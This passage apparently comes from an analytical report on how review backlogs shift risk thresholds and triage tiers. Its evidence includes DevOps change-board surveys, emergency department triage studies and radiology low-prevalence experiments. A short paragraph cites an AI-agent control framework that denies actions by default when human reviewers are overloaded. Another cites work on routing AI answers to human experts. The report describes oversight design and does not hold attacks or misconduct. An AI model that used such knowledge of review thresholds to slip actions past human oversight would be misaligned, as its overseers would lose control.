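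An office that bears only a tenth of the harm from its errors, and counts only that share, will set its review threshold ten times too high by the standard of everyone affected, even if its arithmetic is correct. In the model of telephone advice lines, Wang and colleagues found that errors whose burden falls on the patient can affect the best staffing level differently from errors whose burden falls on the manager. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that a process looks less expensive than it is if customers, auditors or other teams deal with its mistakes.

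But reviewing less can make the queue longer if the same team has to fix the resulting mistakes. If, as before, each downgrade saves half an hour and each harm takes 1,000 hours to repair, and reviews catch 80% of problems, then skipping a review saves time only when the case's chance of harm is below about 0.06%. This threshold is the same however long the queue is.

The case for a higher threshold is strongest when a surge is temporary and the office cannot hire in time. If the surge is permanent, the higher threshold becomes the normal standard, and the office has to justify it as one and explain why it did not add capacity. At a load of 95 cases a day, adding one review place per day would cut the average number of cases in the example office from 19 to about 16, which would save roughly $320 a day. If a place costs $50 a day, the office should hire. At a load of 80, the same place would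 save only about $19 a day, less than it costs. An office considering a much higher threshold should therefore also count the cost of hiring, because a queue long enough to justify that threshold may well be long enough to justify more reviewers.

The model also assumes that a case goes ahead if nobody reviews it. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, instead lets a system block a whole class of actions or deny requests by default when its human reviewers cannot keep up. In the example, an unreviewed case with a 0.5% chance of harm carries an expected loss of $500. If going ahead is worth only $200 to the applicant, refusing the case is better than letting it through.

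A fixed threshold also makes review easier to avoid. Bartolucci and Vivo note that fraudsters and attackers who learn the threshold can aim just below it. They suggest making some checks random, so that nobody can be sure of escaping one.

### Bringing the threshold back down

The formula that raises the threshold when the queue grows also lowers it when the queue shrinks, so an office that accepts the argument during a surge is committed to restoring the earlier level of review afterwards.

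Suppose volume in the example returns to normal but the office keeps the surge threshold of 0.17%. Its reviewers now receive about 45 cases a day, although they can handle 100. Another 35 cases a day that the office used to review now go ahead without review. Skipping those reviews saves about $2,100 a day in review and waiting costs but lets through about $3,500 a day in harm that a review would have caught, so the threshold that was right during the surge now causes a net loss of about $1,400 a day. Even if the original increase was properly approved, this is boundary drift unless someone decided to keep the higher threshold and openly justified doing so.

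A team could prevent this by writing a rule that ties the cut-off to the length of the queue. Wang and Rachev suggest raising the cut-off by a fixed amount for every set number of cases in the backlog. As the backlog clears, the cut-off falls again without a new decision. Leaving the adjustment to individual judgement looks less safe, because people in the laboratory stopped testing too soon when the queue was short.

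The office may also have lost the information it needs to set the threshold correctly. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied a system that either accepts an AI model's answer or sends it to a human expert with a queue. The system learns whether an answer was right only if the expert checks it. If a few lucky early results make one kind of answer look more reliable than it is, the system stops sending that kind to the expert and can't correct its estimate. An office that stops reviewing a type of claim during a surge can likewise go on overrating those claims, because it collects no evidence to the contrary.

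They solve this by using a pessimistic estimate, the lowest accuracy still plausible given the answers checked so far. Types of answer with little evidence then go to the expert more often, although the threshold still depends on the queue. Lykouris and Weng reserve a separate place for posts reviewed mainly to learn from, and limit it to one post at a time so that it does not use up the reviewers' capacity. Below-threshold testing would serve the same purpose in an approval office, provided the office keeps doing it while the queue is long.

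## The case that too much was in the top tier to begin with

Some critics of formal review argue that organisations fill the top tier out of caution, that many of the cases in it never needed a full review, and that a backlog only forces people to notice. On this view, moving cases to a lower tier during a surge corrects an error, and an office that restores its old threshold afterwards repeats it.

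The view depends on the factual claim that most of these cases would have turned out just as well with less review. Researchers have relevant data from software companies and emergency departments.

### Change boards and failed changes

At many companies, a change advisory board or a senior manager has to approve significant software changes before engineers release them. *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), by Google Cloud's research group DORA, reports a survey of almost 1,000 people, mostly engineers and managers, that tested whether this helps.

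Respondents rated statements about how their organisation approves changes, and the researchers combined the answers into two measures, one for formal approval by an outside body and one for a light process that everyone understands. Respondents also reported how often they released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they recovered from failures, and what share of their changes caused a failure that needed fixing. The researchers used these four results to sort teams into elite, high, medium and low performers.

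Respondents whose organisations required formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, and DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with a lower rate of failed changes. DORA's explanation, which its survey data supported, is that approval steps slow down releases, so teams put more changes into each one, and larger releases are more likely to break something. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers.

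Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*, an earlier survey with over 9,200 responses, similarly found that outside approval greatly slowed releases and had "only a negligible effect on reducing failed changes". *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, an article from the software vendor Octopus Deploy, quotes a 2018 book that pooled the surveys from 2014 to 2017 and again found no correlation between outside approval and failed changes.

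The current guidance on DORA's website still relies on the 2019 findings. It recommends that a colleague on the same team check each change during development, that automated tests catch errors early, and that the board spend its time on coordination and on decisions that need senior people. The guidance lists "treating all changes equally" as a common mistake, because reviewers then cannot concentrate on the changes that need their attention. It also advises teams to flag high-risk changes early and give them extra scrutiny. DORA therefore supports a smaller top tier, with peer review for the changes that leave it.

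### What the surveys cannot settle

Each respondent described the approval process and the results at one point in time, so the survey can show that the two are correlated but not which came first. Firms may adopt boards because they are struggling. DORA itself notes that organisations often respond to release problems by adding approvals, and Octopus Deploy writes that some boards begin after a series of failed deployments.

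Suppose, as a made-up example, that 30% of changes fail at firms with fragile systems and 20% at firms with sturdy ones. Only the fragile firms set up boards, and the boards prevent a third of their failures. Both groups then report a 20% failure rate, and a survey finds no association between boards and failures, even though the boards work.

Company size may also explain part of the result. DORA found that organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, and it attributes this to both heavy processes and tightly connected systems, in which one change can break many things. A large company with a board may therefore perform poorly only because its systems are tightly connected. The sample is another limitation, because DORA recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. It probably reached mainly people familiar with DevOps, a movement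 that favours frequent releases and light approval.

The measure of failure is coarse too. The scale for failed changes has six bands, and the best one runs from 0 to 15%. Elite, high and medium performers all had a median in that band. A board that cut a firm's failure rate from 12% to 6% would not have changed the firm's band. The measure also counts a short slowdown and a week-long outage as one failure each, so it would barely change if a board prevented only rare disasters.

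Puppet Labs also found in 2014 that the rate of failed changes did not correlate with any specific practice, including automated testing, so its lack of correlation with approval boards is weak evidence about boards. The 2019 report describes this earlier research as showing that heavy approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates". Taken literally, this would mean that firms with heavy approval had fewer failures, which does not match the 2014 report, so it is probably a mistake.

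Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) likewise linked effective change management to less manual approval, but both companies sell automation, and another survey does not establish cause and effect. A better test would follow the same firms before and after they set up or abolished a board, and compare them with firms that had similar failure rates but made no change. Until someone does that, the surveys are much stronger evidence that boards slow releases than that they prevent no failures.

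### Over-triage in 21 emergency departments

Emergency departments allow a more direct check, because hospitals record what treatment each patient went on to need. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) covers 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. Level 1 on the index is the most urgent.

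Five doctors and three nurses first agreed on what counted as a wrong triage level. A patient at level 2 or 3 was over-triaged if the department used fewer than two types of resource, such as laboratory tests, scans or intravenous fluids. A patient at level 3 was under-triaged if a critical intervention followed, such as mechanical ventilation or certain emergency drugs. The team turned these definitions into an algorithm and refined it on more than 400 records. Clinicians then judged another 200 without seeing the algorithm's results, and their judgments matched those results in 96% of cases.

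Of every 100 visits, nurses placed about 29 too high, 3 too low and 68 correctly. They erred upwards nearly nine times as often as downwards, as the over-classification view would predict. Some of these errors were small, but Sax and colleagues also found that about 7% of all visits were by patients placed at level 2 or 3 who went home without using any resources.

The same nurses who put many patients in the upper levels unnecessarily also missed many of the sickest. Only 66% of patients who needed a critical intervention received level 1 or 2. The rest, including some stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs, waited among patients with milder problems.

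The high rate of over-triage does not justify lowering the level for every patient. If nurses had moved everyone down one level, about 29% of patients would have ended up closer to the correct level and nearly all the others further from it. Lowering levels improves triage only if staff can tell which patients were rated too high, and a long queue gives them less time to work that out.

The definitions also rely on hindsight, since they judge the triage level by what the patient turned out to need, which the nurse may have had no way of knowing on arrival. Suppose a patient arrives with a sudden, severe headache and one scan rules out bleeding in the brain. Level 2 was a reasonable choice, but the algorithm counts it as over-triage. The definitions may also miss some over-triage. Sax and colleagues suggest that a high level can lead doctors to order more tests, and a patient who received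 unneeded tests for that reason would look correctly triaged.

The study did not measure whether assigning the wrong level harmed anyone. It also covers only version 4 of the index, which has since been replaced by version 5. Rates of over-triage differed 2.5-fold between hospitals using the same written rules, which suggests that local habits affect how many patients are placed in the upper levels.

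### Missing the rare harmful case

Putting too many cases in the top tier may also make reviewers more likely to miss the ones that belong there. In visual search experiments, people looking for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, tend to miss it more often when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, describe the original experiment, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

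Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, half of them showing a cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that cancers made up only about 1% of the images. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. They missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 images in a single session and missed 12% of the cancers on average. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

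The two conditions differed in more than the number of cancers, because the radiologists in the session knew that they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the gap, because people should try harder when they believe the patients are real. They could not avoid this difference between the conditions, since radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer.

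A 2003 laboratory experiment with radiologists found that the rarity of disease did not change their overall ability to tell diseased images from healthy ones, although a later analysis of the same data found changes in their confidence. Fleck and Mitroff reported in 2007 that searchers rarely missed rare targets if they could correct their answers. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that part of the effect may therefore be a habit of pressing the "nothing there" button too quickly. But a 2009 reply found that people still often missed some types of rare target even when they could correct themselves.

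Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separated two possible causes of misses: difficulty telling targets from other items, and reluctance to report a target without strong evidence. Rarity had a large effect on this reluctance, which also tends to reduce false alarms, but no reliable effect on people's ability to tell targets from other items. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which may indicate publication bias, and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. They still think missing results are unlikely to overturn the finding.

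The effect was stronger when experimenters told people after every image whether they were right. In some experiments on road hazards and blood cells, it disappeared without this feedback. Caruso and colleagues therefore warn that laboratory studies may overstate the effect in workplaces where feedback is slow or absent. Feedback is usually slow or absent in approval offices. However, radiologists doing ordinary breast screening don't learn the answer after each image either, and they still missed more cancers.

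People who classify items one at a time, without feedback, can drift the opposite way, including milder examples in a category as it becomes rare. Judging whether a project is dangerous may be closer to this than to searching an X-ray. If so, a long run of harmless cases could lead reviewers to call more cases dangerous, which would add to over-classification.

### Whether a smaller top tier would catch more

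Researchers have struggled to remove the low-prevalence effect by other means. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including slowing people down and pairing them up. Only adding short bursts of common targets with feedback worked, and it also raised false alarms. Taking harmless cases out of the top tier therefore looks attractive, because it saves time and makes harmful cases a larger share of those that remain.

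But the sorting will also remove some harmful cases. If reviewers catch a share r of the harmful cases in the full tier and r′ in the smaller one, and the sorting wrongly sends a share s of the harmful cases elsewhere, the smaller tier catches more only if

(1 − s)·r′ > r

With the radiologists' results, r is 70% and r′ is 88%, so s has to stay below about 20%. This limit assumes that nobody catches any of the harmful cases that moved down, which is too pessimistic if those cases still get a peer review. The limit also favours the smaller tier, because the 88% comes from a session in which half the images showed cancer. To reach that proportion in a tier of 1,000 cases with ten harmful ones, an office would have to remove 980 harmless cases and no harmful ones. Caruso and colleagues found that people's judgement shifts more when the difference in prevalence is larger, so halving the tier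 would probably improve the catch rate only a little.

Triage nurses sent a third of critically ill patients to the middle and lower levels. A permitting office has longer to decide than the nurses, who had only minutes, but an error rate that high would more than cancel the gain in attention. The time saved on harmless cases is a more dependable benefit. If the office uses that time to examine the remaining cases more thoroughly, r′ may rise for a reason unrelated to rarity.

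### Two readings of a high approval rate

Critics of review often cite approval rates as evidence that the top tier contains too many cases. Change boards at British financial firms approve over 90% of major changes, according to the Financial Conduct Authority, and users grant most permission requests from AI agents. If reviewers approve almost everything, the review seems unnecessary.

However, a high approval rate by itself is weak evidence that the reviews were unnecessary. In the example office described earlier, a review was worth doing whenever the chance of harm exceeded about 0.1%. Reviewers there would rightly approve well over 99% of the cases near that threshold, and the harm prevented by the few refusals would justify the time spent on all the reviews. An approval rate also doesn't show how many cases reviewers sent back for changes before approving them.

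Submitters may also hold back cases they expect a reviewer to refuse. Suppose a director approves 98 of every 100 large expense claims. The staff may be honest regardless, so the review adds nothing, or they may file only honest claims because they know the director reads them. In the second case, the review works mainly by deterring dishonest claims.

DORA's results are some evidence against both of these possible benefits of change boards. Its failure rate covers changes that reached users, so the rate should be lower whether a board rejects bad changes or discourages engineers from proposing them. The survey did not find a lower rate, though the problems of cause, sample and measurement apply here too.

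An office could tell the two readings apart by randomly dividing claims into three groups, paying them, and auditing them all afterwards. The figures below are invented.

| Group of claims | False claims paid if review adds nothing | False claims paid if staff hold back |
|---|---|---|
| The director reviews them as usual | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| The director skips them, and claimants do not know | 0.2% | 0.3% |
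| The director skips them, and claimants know in advance | 0.2% | 2% |

The difference between the first two groups shows what the director catches, and the difference between the second and third shows what the prospect of review prevents. About 500 claims in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise from 0.2% to 2%, but a rise to 0.3% would take about 39,000 per group. The method suits cases whose harm the office can reverse, such as a false claim whose payment it can recover, but would be indefensible for a chemical plant.

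Planting known bad cases in the normal flow, as Evans and colleagues did, is safer because the office can stop them before they do damage. It shows whether reviewers notice bad cases, and the team suggests it as a routine quality check. It cannot show how many bad cases submitters chose not to submit.

Ordinary records offer weak evidence about whether review deters bad claims. If many claims come in at £49 when full checking starts at £50, claimants are paying attention to the boundary. If refusals were common when a review began and then declined while audits kept finding few false claims, submitters may have learned what the reviewer would refuse. If refusals were rare from the first week, the cases in that tier may never have needed review.

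An office that moves cases to a lower tier during a backlog is roughly repeating the experiment without a control group. At first, submitters still expect a review and behave accordingly, so the results resemble the second row of the table. Once they realise nobody is checking, the results may move towards the third row. A few good months after the change are therefore weak evidence that the cases never belonged in the top tier.

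## Does crowding change the tier? Evidence from emergency triage

To test whether a queue changes how staff classify cases, researchers need thousands of comparable cases, a record of how long the queue was when each one arrived, and written criteria that stayed the same throughout. Emergency departments come closest to meeting these requirements because hospital records show each patient's triage level and how many other patients were there at the time.

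The best-measured study of whether crowding changes triage levels found that levels went up, although most people in the field expect crowding to push them down. The Emergency Nurses Association holds that crowding has lowered them. In *The effect of overcrowding in emergency departments on the admission rate*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2021) note that the American and Canadian triage scales both include warnings to clinicians about "triage drift", the practice of adjusting a patient's level to suit how full the department is, which may harm the patient. Unlike boundary drift, triage drift can disappear when the waiting room empties.

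### Higher levels in a fuller department

Chen and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Emergency Department Crowding on Triage and Hospital Admission Decisions*, analysed 65,065 visits in 2012 to the emergency department of one academic hospital in the south-eastern United States. The department had 59 beds and received about 184 patients a day. Its nurses used the five-level Emergency Severity Index, which the researchers grouped into high (levels 1 and 2), medium (3) and low (4 and 5) acuity. For each arrival, they counted the patients in the department at that time, both in beds and in the waiting room.

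They then fitted a cumulative logit model, which estimates the odds that a patient lands above each boundary between the groups. The odds are the chance that this happens divided by the chance that it does not. The model adjusts for age group, sex, race and main complaint, and lets the odds change with the number of people present.

Each additional patient in the department multiplied the odds of a high-acuity level by 1.011 (95% confidence interval 1.009 to 1.012) and the odds of a medium or high level, rather than a low one, by 1.009. The department held 25 patients at the 10th percentile and 70 at the 90th. That difference of 45 patients multiplies the odds of a high level by 1.011⁴⁵, or about 1.6.

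Chen and colleagues illustrate the result with a common group, white women aged 18 to 40 with abdominal pain. For them, the published estimates give

odds of a high level = 0.057 × 1.982 × 1.011ⁿ

where 0.057 is the baseline, 1.982 is the factor for abdominal pain and n is the number of patients in the department. Converting the odds into chances, and doing the same for the lower boundary, gives these figures:

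| Patients in the department | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 70 | 20% | 64% | 16% |

The chance of a high level rises by about half, and the chance of a low level falls by about a quarter. The medium group stays almost the same size because about as many patients move into it from the low group as move out of it to the high group, so a manager who tracked only that group would miss the shift.

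Raising triage levels can also delay care for the patients who need it most. Suppose 13 of every 100 patients need to be seen at once, and nurses give 20 of the 100 a high level. Even if those 20 include all 13, the urgent patients must compete with seven who could have waited, when doctors have the least time to spare.

### Behaviour or sicker patients

Nurses assigned higher levels when more people were present, but the result doesn't show why. Chen and colleagues suggest that tired and overloaded staff become more cautious and choose whatever seems safest for the patient in front of them. They compare this to a study of parole hearings, in which prisoners were more likely to stay in prison when the hearing came late in the day or long after a meal.

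A nurse who changes a patient's level when the department is crowded could also be applying the criteria correctly. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* (Hinson, Martinez et al., 2018) describes the index as three questions: whether the patient is dying, whether the patient should wait, and how many resources the patient will need. The second answer depends on how long the wait is. Someone with worsening abdominal pain might safely wait twenty minutes but not four hours, so the same patient could deserve level 3 on a quiet morning and level 2 on a busy night. Under the warnings about triage drift, nurses should ignore crowding, but it is hard to judge whether a patient can wait without considering how long.

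A third possibility is that busy hours bring sicker patients. The model had no information on vital signs, time of day or arrival by ambulance, and a complaint such as "abdominal pain" covers both indigestion and a burst appendix. In Seoul, Jung and colleagues found that patients who arrived in the busiest third of cases were slightly older and less likely to have an injury than those in the quietest third. Without adjustment for those differences, 33.5% of patients in the busiest third were at the three most urgent levels, compared with 30.9% in the quietest. Chen and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, but the case mix may explain some or all of the difference in Seoul.

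Data cleaning could also have exaggerated the effect, because Chen and colleagues removed patients who walked out, and people with minor problems are probably the most likely to leave a crowded waiting room. But cleaning removed only about 3% of records for all reasons combined, which is unlikely to explain most of a 50% rise.

The study had no independent judgement of how ill each patient was, which would help to separate these explanations. If nurses were inflating the levels, patients rated high-acuity should have been less ill, on average, on busy days than on quiet days. If busy days brought sicker patients, those rated high-acuity should have been just as ill on busy days as on quiet ones.

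The study is also limited to one hospital and one year. The model treats patients as independent observations, although those who arrive in the same hour usually see the same nurse, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than the narrow confidence interval suggests. It also assumes that each additional patient has the same proportional effect, whether the 26th or the 71st, so it would smooth over any point at which nurses suddenly changed their behaviour. Because it links each decision to the number of patients at that moment, it cannot show whether a habit formed in a busy winter lasted into the spring.

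### Two studies that found no association

Chen and colleagues knew of only one earlier test, which Richardson published in 1998. At a single Australian hospital, it found no relationship between how busy the department was and the triage levels its nurses assigned. Richardson classified days as busy or not busy, with a cutoff of 140 visits for weekdays, so a weekday with 141 visits was grouped with one that had 200 rather than one that had 139. Daily totals also hide the difference between a crowded evening and an empty early morning. An effect that grew gradually, like the one in the American hospital, would be hard to detect this way.

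In *Triage accuracy and causes of mistriage*, Moon, Shim and colleagues (2019) had a second opinion on each patient, which the American study lacked. Three experienced emergency nurses read 1,267 initial nursing records from 20 randomly chosen days at two Korean emergency departments and decided which level each patient should have received. They agreed with the original nurse in 85.3% of cases. The original level was too low in 131 of the 186 errors and too high in 55. Sax and colleagues found the opposite pattern in California, though the two studies defined errors differently.

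An average of 7.55 patients an hour arrived around the time of correct decisions and 7.35 around the time of wrong ones, a difference well within chance. A rough calculation from those averages and their spread suggests that an increase from about four to eleven arrivals an hour could have raised the odds of an error by at most a quarter.

The study by Moon and colleagues does not settle whether crowding changes the tier, because it compared correct decisions with all errors together. If nurses rated more patients too urgent and fewer not urgent enough in busy hours, the total number of errors could stay the same even though the boundary between levels had moved. Arrivals per hour also differ from crowding, since a department can be full of patients who came in the morning and still receive few new ones. And the experts could judge only what the nurse had written down. If a hurried nurse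 never asked about chest pain, the record would not mention it, and the low level would look correct.

### Errors by time of day in Brazil

Hinson and colleagues studied 96,071 adult visits to a hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil, between 2013 and 2015. At the end of each visit, the treating doctor assigned a second triage level, knowing by then what the patient had needed. The nurse's and doctor's levels fell in different groups in 16,426 cases, about 17%.

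The study did not measure crowding, but it reported errors by time of arrival. Dividing the number of visits in each part of the day by the length of the study gives a rough idea of how busy that part was. The odds below are relative to patients who arrived between 5 and 9 p.m.

| Time of arrival | Adult visits per hour | Odds that level 3 was too high | Odds that level 4 or 5 was too low |
|---|---|---|---|
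| 8 am to 1 pm | 6.2 | 1.23 | 1.75 |
| 1 pm to 5 pm | 5.9 | 1.07 | 1.37 |
| 5 pm to 9 pm | 5.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 pm to 1 am | 3.3 | 0.76 | 1.04 |
| 1 am to 8 am | 1.4 | 0.84 | 1.77 |

Over-triage to level 3 roughly followed the number of arrivals. It was most common in the busy morning and least common at night, which fits the American result. Nurses under-triaged patients more often in the busiest hours, but just as often between 1 and 8 in the morning, when very few people came. Something other than volume must explain the early-morning errors, perhaps fatigue or a different kind of patient.

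Staffing and patient volume both vary by hour, so the table supports no firm conclusion about load. The doctors may also have been influenced by the nurse's level when choosing their own, which would hide some errors. Still, errors in both directions were more common in the morning rush than in the early evening. This is consistent with haste making triage less accurate in general, and it is a reason to count errors in each direction separately.

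### The same level but less monitoring

A nurse also chooses where to send a patient, and crowding can affect that choice even if the triage level stays the same. *Evaluating the effect of emergency department crowding on triage destination* (O'Connor, Gatien and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 500 visits in 2010 to two emergency departments of a large Ottawa hospital. All the patients had chest pain or shortness of breath, were rated level 2 on the Canadian triage scale, and went home after treatment. Level 2 means a possible threat to life, and the guidelines recommend that a doctor see such patients within 15 minutes.

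The departments had a monitored area, where machines continuously tracked patients' heartbeat and breathing, and a non-monitored area for less acute patients. Hospital guidelines tied a patient's area to the triage level but gave the nurse some discretion. O'Connor and colleagues called a department crowded when it held more than 1.5 patients per bed. Nurses sent 25.0% of these patients to the non-monitored area when the department was crowded and 16.3% when it was not.

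Every patient in the sample had the same triage level on file, but those in the non-monitored area received less attention, a difference that tier statistics do not capture. Staff ordered a complete blood count for about 67% of them, against 99% in the monitored area. In crowded conditions they waited an average of 132 minutes for a doctor, compared with 99 minutes for monitored patients. O'Connor and colleagues suggest that nurses may have chosen the non-monitored area to spare patients the wait for a monitored bed. If so, the average waits show no benefit, though nurses may have sent the patients who looked least ill there, and doctors would rightly have seen those patients later.

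The study found no sign of harm. About 9% of patients who arrived in crowded conditions came back within 14 days, against 12% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. But the researchers had planned for a return rate of 20% and found only about 10%, so the sample was too small to detect a moderate effect. It also left out everyone the hospital admitted, which would probably include a patient sent to the wrong area with a heart attack. The comparison did not adjust for time of day or for how ill patients looked, and a single researcher who knew the hypothesis extracted the data. The evidence that crowding shifts patients towards the non-monitored area is therefore only suggestive, and the effect on patients is unknown.

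### What nurses describe

Nurses' accounts are less ambiguous than the figures. *A Deeper Exploration of How ED Nurses Triage* (2018), a trade article, reports on focus groups with 26 American emergency nurses. They described "quick look" triage, in which a nurse assigns a level without measuring vital signs, and said they adjusted levels to fix patient flow problems. Lisa Wolf, the lead researcher, says the nurses "triaged the emergency department to facilitate flow" instead of assigning the level that fitted the patient. A 2010 observational study found that levels depended partly on how many patients were in the department and which clinicians were on shift.

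The article does not give the direction of these adjustments. A nurse who wants to move someone quickly out of the waiting room could raise the level to get a bed or lower it to send the patient to a fast-track area. In another trade interview, *Root out under triage in the ED*, Wolf says she believes that nurses across the United States assign patients levels that are too low, and lists patient volume and wait times among the influences. Her interviews with 26 volunteers are good evidence that some nurses knowingly adjust levels to manage the department, but they cannot show how common the practice is. Nurses who remember bending the rules may also not know whether they raised or lowered levels more often over a year.

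*Assessments Under Pressure* (Gorick, McGee and Smith, 2025) describes similar pressure, based on interviews with 11 triage nurses in England and Scotland in 2024. One nurse described a corridor full of people who all needed observations, where the only option was to pick out whoever looked sickest. As nurses gained experience, they relied less on structured assessment and more on intuition. Experienced nurses' quick judgements may be accurate, but they leave little to check afterwards, because the nurse may not be able to name the criterion that decided the level.

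Some evidence from telephone triage suggests that shorter assessments miss urgent problems more often. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage in England* examined how often a hospital admitted callers within 24 hours after a clinician on the phone had judged their problem less urgent. The odds of this were 66% higher for calls under five minutes than for calls of 10 to 15 minutes. The study did not measure how many callers were waiting, so it cannot show whether a queue made the calls shorter. Differences between clinicians were also much larger than the effect of call length.

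### Admission to a crowded hospital

After assessment, a doctor decides whether to admit the patient or send them home. Admission resembles a top review tier in that it gives the patient more attention and uses scarce capacity. A doctor who reserved beds for the patients who needed them most would presumably admit fewer borderline patients when the hospital was full.

The studies found that crowding increased patients' chance of admission. Chen and colleagues found that each additional patient in the department raised the odds of admission by 0.7%. In their example of young women with abdominal pain, the chance of admission rose by about 25% as the department went from 25 patients to 75. An earlier study by Gorski and colleagues at another academic hospital found a similar increase as the number of people waiting grew.

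Jung and colleagues examined 73,776 adult visits in 2018 to a large Seoul hospital whose adult emergency area had 45 beds and 20 chairs. They divided patients into thirds by the number of people present on arrival. The hospital admitted 21.6% of patients in the least crowded third, 22.8% in the middle one and 26.7% in the most crowded, when 71 people were typically present. After adjusting for age, sex, complaint, arrival by ambulance and time of day, the odds of admission were 28% higher in the most crowded third than in the least crowded.

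Crowding made no detectable difference at the two most urgent triage levels, probably because doctors admit many of those patients anyway. The odds of admission rose by 22% at level 3, 29% at level 4 and 95% at level 5, the least urgent. Jung and colleagues had expected the largest change among "grey zone" patients at levels 3 and 4, where the right decision is uncertain. They suggest that level 5 stood out because their specialist hospital sees many patients with mild complaints who also have a serious underlying disease.

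The share of patients at level 5 was 13.8% in the least crowded third and 13.3% in the most crowded, so there is no sign that nurses moved large numbers of people down to level 5 when the department was busy. Such triage drift could also have produced the same pattern, because doctors would have found more level 5 patients who needed a bed.

Both research teams favour the doctor's workload as the explanation. To send a borderline patient home safely, the doctor may have to repeat tests, watch for improvement, arrange follow-up and explain the plan. Admitting the patient passes that work to the ward. Chen and colleagues cite research by Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes in which more admitted patients left hospital within 24 hours when the emergency department was crowded. This supports the workload explanation, because if busy days simply brought sicker patients, we would not expect more of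 these short stays.

This way of saving effort probably makes the crowding worse. Admitted patients often wait in the emergency department until a ward bed is free, so each avoidable admission can keep a space occupied for longer. The doctor saves time, but the next shift inherits a more crowded department and patients in the waiting room wait longer. Chen and colleagues also tested whether the number of admitted patients already waiting for beds affected doctors' decisions. Adding this number to the model did not improve its predictions, which suggests that doctors did not admit fewer patients when beds were short. This test is weak because the total patient count already included those patients.

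### Intensive care and maternity

Chen and colleagues also summarise a study of a cardiac intensive care unit, in which KC and Terwiesch found a link between how full the unit was and the rate at which it discharged patients. Unlike emergency doctors, intensive care doctors control a fixed number of beds themselves. When the unit is full and a new patient needs a bed, they must first decide who can leave. If a full unit leads them to move patients out sooner, those patients receive less monitoring than they would have in a quiet week.

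Freeman, Savva and Scholtes studied a maternity unit where midwives could refer women in labour to an obstetrician. Midwives were more likely to refer complex cases when the unit was busy. A referral raises the level of care and reduces the midwife's workload, much as admitting a patient does for a busy emergency doctor. It may also be good practice, because a complicated birth takes more of a midwife's time, which is scarcest when several women are in labour at once.

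### Towards whatever relieves the person deciding

These results do not support a general rule that load lowers the tier. Under load, emergency doctors admitted more patients and midwives referred more, while Ottawa nurses sent more patients to the area with less monitoring. Each decision could make work easier for the person making it. The doctor and the midwife passed a demanding case to someone else, and the nurse avoided having to find a monitored bed when few were free.

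The higher triage levels in the American hospital fit this pattern less well. Assigning level 2 instead of level 3 does not shorten the assessment, but it spares the nurse from deciding whether a worrying patient can wait for hours in a crowded room, and from blame if the patient collapses there. Caution explains the result equally well, and the study did not measure the nurses' workload or their reasons.

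The pattern is best supported for admission. Studies at three hospitals in two countries found that admissions were more common when the department was crowded. Their estimates for each additional patient were close, at 1.007 in both the American study of triage and the Seoul study, and 1.011 in the study by Gorski and colleagues, which counted only patients waiting for treatment. All three hospitals were academic centres, and none of the studies assigned crowding at random, so sicker patients on busy days may account for part of the increase. The evidence on triage levels is mixed. One large study found a rise, an Australian study found no change, and a Korean study found no change in overall accuracy. The only evidence on the choice of treatment area is one small pilot study.

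The idea of relief is also too flexible if applied only after seeing the results, because almost any decision can be described as easier in some respect. To test it, researchers would have to say in advance which choice saves the decider work and look for a case where that choice conflicts with caution. The Ottawa study comes close to such a case, because keeping a patient with chest pain on a monitor is the cautious choice and the nurses did it less often when the department was full. A stronger test would combine the Korean and American methods. Experts who did not know how busy the department had been would assign triage levels to several thousand old records, and researchers would compare these with the original levels at each degree of crowding, counting upward and downward errors separately.

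If the idea is right, the effect of a backlog in an approval office depends on who does the extra work that top-tier claims require. A clerk who has to do the fuller check on an expense claim personally has a reason to avoid it when forty other claims are waiting. If the director does the fuller check instead, the same clerk may start sending up borderline claims to be rid of them. The top tier would then grow during the backlog, and the director, whose own queue was getting longer, would have a reason to look less closely.

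## Do fast routes fail more often? Evidence from IT change management

An engineer can get a change past the approval queue by calling it an emergency. If overloaded IT departments let this happen, the share of emergency changes should grow when approvals are slow, and changes that took the fast route should cause more outages than similar changes that got a full review. The best figures come from a review of British financial firms and two audits of the US State Department. Some companies have also explained how their own fast routes caused outages.

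### Waiting for the change board

Besides standard, normal and emergency changes, many firms have a class of major changes, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, defines as high-risk or high-impact. These usually need approval from managers and from the change advisory board, a group that assesses, prioritises, authorises and schedules changes.

A board that meets on fixed days makes people wait even when it has few cases. If it meets every Thursday and accepts requests until noon on Tuesday, an engineer who finishes a change on Tuesday afternoon has to wait nine days. If a customer expects the change by the weekend, the engineer has a reason to describe it as an emergency, although a missed meeting is not one under the ITIL definition. The person who approves emergencies may have only the engineer's description to judge by.

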